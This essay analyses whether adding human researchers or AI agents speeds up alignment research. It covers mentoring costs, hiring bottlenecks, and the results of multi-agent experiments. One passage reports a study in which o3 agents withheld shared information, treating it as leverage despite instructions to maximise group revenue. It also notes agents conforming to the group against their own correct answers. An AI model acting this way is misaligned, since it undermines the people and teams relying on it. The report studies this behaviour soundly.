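| Dividing the work | Often easy, but harder in finished products | Hard until somebody defines the parts | Testimony and analogy |
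| Duplication | Crowding into popular topics | Little among leaders, perhaps some reinvention | Figures from one cohort, and testimony |

### Ramp-up and mentors' time

The most detailed figures come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs experienced mentors with people entering AI safety research, a field that includes alignment. According to its programme description, *Summer 2026*, several mentors of empirical projects offer one hour of meetings a week and answer messages in between. The Alignment Research Center, which works on a mathematical theory of how neural networks behave, offers at least an hour, and two or three hours are not uncommon. In agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems, the default is an hour with each fellow plus a two-hour group meeting.

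One hour of meetings a week takes 2.5 percent of a mentor's 40-hour week, and three hours take 7.5 percent. With a three-month ramp-up, the break-even formula gives 3.1 months at one hour and 3.2 months at three. At these levels, the break-even time depends almost entirely on how long the newcomer takes to become productive. However, mentors also spend time outside scheduled meetings reading drafts, answering questions and thinking of projects.

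Nobody has measured the full ramp-up time in alignment research, but it may be short for carefully selected newcomers doing empirical work. *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (2025), a call for applicants in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), offers each pair of fellows 90 minutes of supervision a week for 12 weeks. It reports that the typical fellow publishes a paper at a leading conference as joint first author. The source is an advertisement, and only about eight candidates reach the 12-week stage, but it suggests that some newcomers produce useful work within months.

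Learning to work without supervision seems to take longer. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and some said that a three-month project was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Interviewees also identified "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and decide when to drop them, as perhaps the hardest skill to develop. Conceptual work probably depends more on this skill, since nobody can hand the newcomer a well-defined experiment. Newcomers to it therefore probably take longer to become productive, though this is only an inference from the interviews.

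Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, surveyed mentors about what they gave up to teach. Ninety-five percent said time spent on one more fellow would have come out of their own projects. Far fewer mentors than expected found the programme had advanced their own research agenda. The researchers thought first-time mentors had expected too much from ten weeks. These figures are nearly three years old and come from one cohort, but they confirm that mentoring takes time experienced researchers would otherwise spend on research.

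Whether mentoring a fellow is a net loss to the field depends on what the fellow does later. Suppose a mentor spends four hours a week on a fellow for 12 weeks, including reading and messages, for a total of 48 hours, or 1.2 working weeks. If an hour of the mentor's time is worth ten of the fellow's, the fellow makes up for it with 12 weeks of useful work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of evidence on hiring, gives MATS's figure that 80 percent of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety. If the other 20 percent contribute nothing, those who stay each need to contribute 15 weeks of useful work. Most of them probably do, unless the mentor was working on a problem that the fellow's work doesn't help with at all.

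### Whether mentors are the limit

Applicants are plentiful. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows completed applications rising from 878 to 2,210 within three cohorts. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications, excluding duplicates, and 126 offers. Mentors ranked 189 applicants, so at most 63 more people on their lists could have received offers, although mentors might have ranked more people if they had more places. Across all research fellowships, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish in 2026, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

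The hiring managers and research leads that MATS interviewed said the bottleneck was at the next stage. Technical organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, and each could supervise only a few well. Organisations therefore hired people who needed almost no supervision, even when they had money for more staff. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports a similar preference for people who can lead work independently from the start. These organisations mostly avoid the project delays that Brooks attributed to training because they don't hire people who need it, but they grow more slowly as a result.

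Willing mentors are less scarce than this suggests. MATS expected to have about 80 places in its winter 2024–25 programme, but 87 prospective mentors applied and asked for 223 fellows in total. MATS co-director Ryan Kidd wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the winter 2026 programme had accepted only 27 percent of mentor applicants. Many researchers are evidently willing to supervise someone for a few months, though MATS doesn't consider all of them suitable. The hiring managers were mostly describing the larger commitment of supervising a permanent employee.

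Kidd also reported that mentor applications were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, while the number of deployed researchers was growing by a factor of 1.25. At that rate, the field would be six times as large after eight years. Kidd discussed making it 10 to 100 times as large in that time, which would require growth by a factor of 1.33 to 1.78 a year.

Research managers could ease the shortage by taking over some of the supervision. At MATS, they meet fellows and mentors, track progress and help when a project is stuck. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls research management a substantial bottleneck. The jobs are hard to fill because they require both management skills and some knowledge of the research, and most people drawn to the field want to do research themselves. But a good research manager does not need to be a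 great researcher, so organisations could recruit from a wider pool.

The evidence that research managers help is encouraging, but it rests on self-reported estimates. In the survey by Rocket and colleagues, the median mentor and the median fellow each reported getting 10 percent more done because of their research managers. The median fellow also reported gaining ten productive hours, which is about 2.5 percent of the working time in a ten-week programme. Both estimates can be right if the managers mainly kept people from working on the wrong things, but they may be rough guesses.

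Some senior researchers consider supervision a better use of their time than research. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had much more impact by making 10 to 20 other researchers better. If he makes 15 people 10 percent more productive, that adds one and a half people's work, more than most researchers could add alone. He also thought many researchers supervise only grudgingly. A survey of volunteer mentors would miss most of them.

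Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that more people could accelerate the work of Google DeepMind's safety team. A recruitment notice is likely to make this claim, and this one gives no figures, but it does show that the people running a large alignment team don't believe they have reached the point of negative returns.

### Communication

Empirical projects in training programmes usually involve little communication between teams. A few fellows work on a question with a mentor, and their evaluation or experiment does not have to fit together with other teams' work. Adding a project therefore adds few of the communicating pairs that Brooks's formula counts. Some mentors share infrastructure, which takes coordination to set up but saves each team from building its own.

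People who develop a theory together need to know more about each other's work. MATS expects a typical fellow at the Alignment Research Center to spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research. That is an upper limit on coordination time, because some collaboration, such as working through a proof with a colleague, is itself research. If the fellow spent the whole quarter coordinating with ten colleagues, each colleague would take up 2.5 percent of the fellow's time. Under the earlier communication model, output would then peak at about 20 people, unless the group, as it grew, capped the share of time each person spent coordinating.

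Farquhar and Shah say that a shared mission lets their team coordinate in ways other teams struggle to. They select for people who broadly accept the team's approach, an overall plan made up of many different bets, though members disagree about the details. Selecting for agreement could reduce the communication each new member adds. It may also leave the team with fewer people who would start something different, and Soares's model suggests that those people matter if the current approach is wrong.

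### Dividing the work

Many empirical questions have parts that people can define and check separately. One team can build a test of whether a model conceals information while another tests whether it can carry out a cyberattack, and each team can tell when its test runs. This work is therefore more like the Equational Theories Project than Polymath, although a test that runs may not measure what people care about.

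Applying the results to a commercial product is harder to divide among people. MATS found that frontier AI companies treat this as a separate job from research. A change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Brooks described software construction as having many parts that affect each other in the same way, so his warning about adding people late seems most relevant here. This conclusion rests on a comparison between kinds of work, since nobody has published data on alignment teams that added people late.

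Conceptual work is often hard to divide among people. The agent foundations mentor in MATS's programme judges applicants' suitability as roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill, so someone with five out of ten in both would score 25, while someone with a nine and a one would score 9. A mathematician may not see which theorems would be useful without some philosophical skill, and a philosopher who lacks mathematics may not be able to check a proof. This is one mentor's rule of thumb, but it suggests why hiring two specialists may not replace one person with both skills.

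Some theoretical work can still be divided among people. The Alignment Research Center expects most of its fellows to work on several projects during their stay, so it can evidently define projects small enough for a newcomer. A theory group may be able to divide its work this way once it has an agenda, even if one person took years to find that agenda.

Hiring patterns fit this division. MATS calls people who create new research agendas "connectors" and people who run experiments on existing ones "iterators". Most organisations MATS interviewed wanted iterators at the time, and the report's author explained that one connector typically founds an organisation and everyone else iterates. This resembles Soares's picture of a leader with helpers. But organisations keep hiring iterators well beyond the one or two collaborators he had in mind, so his twofold limit probably doesn't apply to empirical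 agendas.

### Duplication and crowding

If Soares is right that every leader goes in a new direction, the leaders of conceptual work duplicate little of each other's research. The critics who thought the field rewarded originality saw a different kind of duplication, in which researchers reinvent ideas from neighbouring fields instead of learning them, but neither they nor Soares has counted examples.

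Most newcomers are not leaders in Soares's sense, and they appear to crowd into the same research areas. At the end of MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, 52 percent of the talks that Rocket and colleagues counted featured interpretability. MATS considered that area over-represented and planned to support more work on evaluations and on supervising advanced AI. Crowding makes duplication more likely, but the figure doesn't show that work was wasted, because two interpretability projects need not duplicate each other.

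*The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) attributes this to newcomers' tendency to drift from hard problems to easy ones. If so, doubling the number of people could nearly double the empirical work while adding little to the conceptual work. Other critics suspect that growth even reduces the number of new directions, because large communities push their members towards agreement. One of them thought that almost every current agenda was at least five years old, despite many new research groups. Supporters of growth reply that ten thousand researchers could work in hundreds of separate organisations, which would leave room for disagreement. Both sides rely on impressions of the field, and the answer depends on whether a new variant of an old agenda counts as new.

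### The complaint about newcomers

Some people in the field think that its growth does harm. They complain that the researchers most likely to make progress on alignment are busy dealing with newcomers instead. One critic who had interviewed leading researchers said that they often, though not all of them, found their surroundings worse for thinking because more of the people around them lacked context. If these researchers are right, newcomers can slow down even a research direction they never join. Adding people could then reduce total progress, much as in Brooks's law, where experienced programmers lose time to training new ones.

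Whether the gains from adding people exceed the losses depends on how much the newcomers can contribute. Suppose ten leading researchers each lose a tenth of their time to a hundred newcomers, so the field loses the equivalent of one leader's work. If each newcomer contributes a twentieth as much as a leader, together they add the work of five. But if only the leaders can make progress on the central problem, adding newcomers just slows that progress. The two sides can therefore agree about how much time is lost and still disagree about whether the field is better off.

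Kidd said he did not really understand the worry about quality, since programmes and funders can reject weak candidates. Critics answered that a large group of rejected applicants creates pressure to lower standards and learns to imitate whatever the selectors look for. One critic said that the quality of the median MATS participant had clearly fallen over several cohorts, and that half of the participants could barely explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disputed this, saying that mentor ratings, job placements and scores on a programming test had all risen. He suggested that the critic was noticing a shift from theoretical to empirical research.

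MATS's later data don't fully support either of them. MATS (2026) found that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four cohorts before summer 2026, with no visible trend. It also found that scores on the programming test helped predict who was admitted but not how mentors later rated the fellows, so higher scores are poor evidence of better researchers. The stable ratings don't rule out the critic's complaint, because the mentors changed between cohorts and a mentor who wants experiments done may give a high rating to someone with little interest in the conceptual problem.

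These ratings concern the newcomers, but the complaint is also about their effect on the people around them. The survey by Rocket and colleagues shows that mentors give up research time, but it covers people who chose to mentor and doesn't estimate how much research they lost. Testing the complaint would require recording how senior researchers, including those who never volunteered to mentor, spend their time as the field grows, and then deciding how much the newcomers' own work is worth.

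## Adding AI agents instead of people

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. An organisation can start another copy of an agent within seconds. Copying avoids most of the training that new people need in Brooks's argument, but agents still have to communicate, and copies may duplicate each other's work more than people do. In experiments with small teams, adding agents has often improved results little or made them worse. But teams of agents have finished very large projects whose results a computer could check.

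### What changes when the workers are copies

All copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a new agent has the same skills and general knowledge as those already at work. It still has to learn about the project, but it can read the same code and notes as the others. If this takes ten minutes and no other agent has to stop and explain anything, the break-even time is ten minutes, compared with 3.75 months for the human newcomer in the earlier example. Even a project a day from its deadline could gain from such an agent.

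An agent goes through another, shorter ramp-up period each time it starts afresh. It can hold only a limited amount of text at a time, and a new session usually has only what somebody wrote down about earlier ones. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project in which 16 agents worked through nearly 2,000 sessions. If each session began with ten minutes of reading, the reading would take about 330 hours of agent time.

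Agents communicate mainly by writing text that other agents have to read. Developers measure this text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. If ten agents each write 1,000 tokens and read what the other nine wrote, they read 90,000 tokens in total. With twenty agents, the total is 380,000. An agent reads much faster than a person, but the reading costs money and takes up space that the agent needs for its own work.

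Duplication may get worse with AI agents, because copies of an agent given the same instructions tend to start in the same way, while people differ in training and habits. In the earlier example, ten different approaches had a 65 percent chance of at least one success. If ten copies all choose the same approach, the chance is 10 percent. A manager can assign each copy a different approach, but only after someone has thought of ten.

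### Which tasks gain from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and six benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
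- A centralised team has a lead agent that hands out work and checks the results.
- Agents in a decentralised team debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent and some direct discussion.

The table gives the average success rate of a single agent and the relative change for the best and worst kind of team.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
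| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis benefited from more agents because they could work on its parts separately. One agent read news about regulation, another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third had useful work to do.

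These losses differ somewhat from those Brooks described, because Kim and colleagues gave each team about the same total reasoning budget as a single agent, so each member got only a share of it. This is like comparing one person who works for twelve months with three people who work for four months each. If the three achieve less, they have wasted some of their time, but that doesn't show that adding two people for the full twelve months would do harm. The budgets also don't seem to have been completely equal. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had only a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used more tokens.

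The budgets were also small, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, or roughly 3,600 words. A team sharing so few tokens can easily use many of them on messages. The number of turns the agents took rose with roughly the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a team more than tripled the turns. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less and less beyond five.

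Across the six benchmarks, extra agents were unlikely to help once a single agent succeeded at more than about 45 percent of the tasks. The later journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 94 percent of validation cases from two of the benchmarks. It presents the threshold as a practical rule for choosing between one agent and several, not a universal principle. That caution is sensible because the best teams still gained slightly on office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63 percent of the time. Only financial analysis showed a large gain, so the threshold may partly reflect how easy those tasks were to divide.

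If the rule holds, better models make teams of agents less useful on the same tasks. But people also give better models harder tasks, and a single agent may fail most of those.

Other reports suggest that a model's ability to collaborate is partly separate from its ability to work alone. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), models that do well alone often do worse when they have to collaborate. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models together did worse than one.

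### Adding copies to a discussion

Extra agents can make answers worse even when each one adds computing time. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a model, each with its own personality and area of expertise, discuss exam questions. The copies took turns for three rounds, reading everything the others had written so far, and then the first copy gave the team's answer.

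As the team grew, the accuracy of the larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, typically rose to a peak and then fell, while the accuracy of versions about a tenth of the size only fell. Returns were negative on abstract algebra, where eight copies of the larger Llama model used more computing time than one copy but scored 27 percentage points lower.

Li and colleagues used filler text to make every discussion equally long, to test whether the length of the discussion, rather than the number of agents, was confusing the models. Accuracy still peaked and then fell. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61 percent with two agents, 73 percent with four and 65 percent with eight. But they used only 17 questions per subject and repeated each test three times, so the drop from 73 to 65 percent is a difference of four correct answers out of 51, which could easily be due to chance. The 27-point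 drop for Llama amounts to 14 answers and is harder to attribute to chance.

Extra agents also have little to do on exam questions, which rarely have parts that agents can divide among themselves, and copies of one model add no new knowledge. Exam questions are therefore close to the worst case for a team, and results on them are weak evidence about agents working on different parts of a large project.

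Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimated how many independent agents a team of N agents is worth. They used a formula from survey statistics:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) measures how closely the agents' answers agree, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten agents are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and thirty are worth about 1.9. As long as ρ stays the same, adding agents can't raise this figure above 1 ÷ ρ, which is 2 in this example.

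In one experiment, researchers tested up to 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on difficult questions. When the copies debated, thirty were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.8 independent agents, depending on the type of question. On hard arithmetic problems, thirty copies that reconsidered their own answers without seeing the others' were equivalent to about six. On hard multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed almost completely before any discussion (ρ was about 0.97), so keeping them apart would not have helped. The agents mostly repeated one another's answers, unlike the men in Ringelmann's experiments, who pulled less hard in a group.

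Debate improved the agents' answers about as much as having each agent review its own answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna tried several changes, including to how the copies communicated, but only mixing models from different developers raised the ceiling on the effective number.

The effective number of agents can make a team look worse than it is, because two agents that both find the right answer count as redundant, although a user would be happy with either. The formula also applies only to agents answering the same question. Thirty copies working on thirty different tasks do not duplicate each other's work, even if they reason alike.

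### Doubling a team and counting its tokens

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents that needed information from each other. Each agent started with some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks to complete, each requiring four pieces. Agents could request and share information at no cost, and their instructions were to maximise the whole group's revenue. The table shows how many tasks teams completed in 20 rounds, with results for a simple program that always requested, shared and submitted everything it should.

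| Agents' model | 10 agents | 20 agents | Returns exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 0.63 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | −0.05 |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | 1.09 |
| Simple program | 204 | 400 | 0.97 |

Doubling the number of agents raised output for seven of the eight models tested. The exception, DeepSeek-R1, completed slightly fewer tasks, but the uncertainty was more than ten times the size of the drop. These results suggest diminishing returns for most models and give no good evidence of negative returns. However, each new agent came with its own tasks, so the available work doubled too. Adding agents to a project with a fixed amount of work would be a harder test.

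Yadav and colleagues also report that efficiency fell steeply with 20 agents, but their figures for ten and 20 agents are not equivalent. The figures for 20 agents equal the number of completed tasks divided by 400, roughly the most that 20 agents could complete. The figures for ten agents count only tasks for which an agent already had the information.

Some models did badly because they didn't share information. Ten agents using o3 completed only 17 percent as many tasks as the simple program, and in their written reasoning they often treated information as something to bargain with. When the researchers added a bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task's value for each piece, o3's output nearly tripled. Brooks worried about the time people spend communicating, but these agents could communicate without penalty, and teams produced less because they communicated too little.

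Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied team size more widely. They had between 1 and 32 agents build eight small web applications, using a version of the Kimi K2 model, and found that token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents. Because this measure is the team's total token use divided by the number of agents, its minimum does not show that eight is the ideal team size.

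Suppose one agent uses 10,000 tokens, eight agents use 24,000 and sixteen use 64,000. The average per agent falls from 10,000 to 3,000 and then rises to 4,000, while the total rises throughout, as it did in the experiment. The lower average may only mean that each agent had less to do. Wu and colleagues did not measure how team size affected the quality of the applications or their build time, so their lowest average can't be used to tell where adding agents stops helping.

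They also built a version of Brooks's surgical team, in which a coordinator passes work to specialised agents. On five applications, it completed 84 percent of the required functions, compared with 51 percent for MetaGPT, another system for organising agents. But it used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT, so the team's organisation may not explain the difference. In a separate comparison, it completed 86 percent and Claude Code, a coding agent, completed 82 percent. The two used about as many tokens, but the surgical team took a third longer.

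### Large projects with checkable results

All these experiments used models weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, and most gave them short tasks. In August 2026, a much larger team of newer agents took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians had proved it in the 1990s, but they expected writing the proof in a form a computer could check to take years.

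Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that dozens of Claude agents worked on the proof. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, the language that the Equational Theories Project used. The agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof, so less than 3 percent went unused, although this doesn't count failed attempts.

The agents shared a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform, describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. The platform tracks which theorems depend on which others and organises the work into "missions" that agents or people can take on in parallel. An agent that needs a theorem has to know what the theorem states but not how another agent proved it, which is the same separation Parnas wanted between modules of a program.

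Lean also reduces serial work. It accepts a placeholder for a missing proof, so one agent can use a theorem while another is still trying to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* notes that the finished proof contains no placeholders.

The project Carlini described shows that the approach also works for some software. For $20,000, its 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler can build the Linux operating system. As with a proof, the agents have a clear test of whether the result works, because they can run the compiler on existing programs.

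Nobody repeated either project with fewer agents, so we can't calculate a returns exponent from them. For the Fermat proof, the exponent would be 0.5 if a quarter as many agents would have needed 22 days, and 1 if they would have needed 44. The projects also can't show how close the teams were to Trammell's ceiling on usable research. But they show that a team of dozens of agents can finish a very large job, which the experiments with small teams might have led people to doubt.

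The Fermat project may have succeeded because its newer agents were more capable, because they had a published proof to divide up, or because the proof checker settled whether a step was correct, so they didn't have to debate it. The project had all three advantages, so their effects are hard to separate. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same work thought the result showed a great deal about what formalisation can now do, but nothing about mathematics. Finding a new proof might have been much harder to divide among dozens of agents.

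### Automated alignment researchers

Some alignment research has a similar form, because researchers can score a model's failure and test whether a new training method improves the score. An organisation could limit duplication by giving different failures to different agents, and each agent could tell from the score whether its method had worked. Work on a single failure may be harder to divide, because an agent has to train a model, test it and look at the results before it knows what to try next. The steps therefore come in a fixed order, as they did in Minecraft. Several agents could try different methods at the same time, but copies might well choose similar ones.

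Somebody also has to notice a failure and decide how to measure it before any of this can start. The Fermat proof and the compiler are weak evidence about whether agents can do this, because people had already decided what both teams had to produce.

### Whether judging becomes the limit

If agents can produce proposals and results faster than anyone can assess them, adding more agents will do little good. Suppose agents write 1,000 proposals a week, of which 100 are worth pursuing, and senior researchers have time to read 50. If the researchers pick those 50 at random, they will find about five good ones.

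Now suppose a model sorts the proposals first and classifies each one correctly 60 percent of the time. It passes 60 good proposals and 360 poor ones, so the 50 the researchers read will include about seven good ones. If the model is right 80 percent of the time, it passes 80 good proposals and 180 poor ones, and about 15 of the 50 will be good.

With ten times as many agents writing proposals of the same quality, the researchers would still find seven or 15 good ones a week. Better sorting would help them more than extra agents. Alignment research done by people has a similar shortage of supervisors, but the number of agents waiting for attention can grow much faster than the number of people.

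Agents may be able to avoid some of this judging by trying the proposals instead, when the experiments take few resources and have a clear score. This is harder for resource-intensive experiments and for conceptual work, where a finished argument may be as difficult to assess as the proposal for it. Interpreting even a good score takes some judgement, since a method can improve the score without fixing the problem people care about.

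Using more agents as reviewers could also help, but copies of one model may miss the same errors. Three reviewers that each miss 20 percent of errors would together miss less than 1 percent if their misses were independent, but still 20 percent if they always missed the same ones. The results on mixed teams suggest using reviewers based on different models, though Bertalanič and Fortuna tested exam questions and arithmetic, not reviews of research.

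Agents may also check less carefully when they share responsibility. In human groups, psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, where each member does less about a problem because others could deal with it. Li and colleagues cite a study by Dahlia Shehata and Ming Li (2026) that found a related "bystander effect" in which agents went along with the group even when they had worked out the correct answer themselves. Each reviewer could therefore check less when an organisation adds more of them.

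Building checks into a team's work may help. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams in which a lead agent or other members checked the work made 23 percent fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent agents made about 5 percent more. The teams with checks still succeeded at only about as many tasks as a single agent, so other losses offset the benefit of catching errors. Making one agent responsible for checking is likely to help most when agents can recognise a problem but leave it to others. It would help less when none of the agents can judge the merits of a research proposal.
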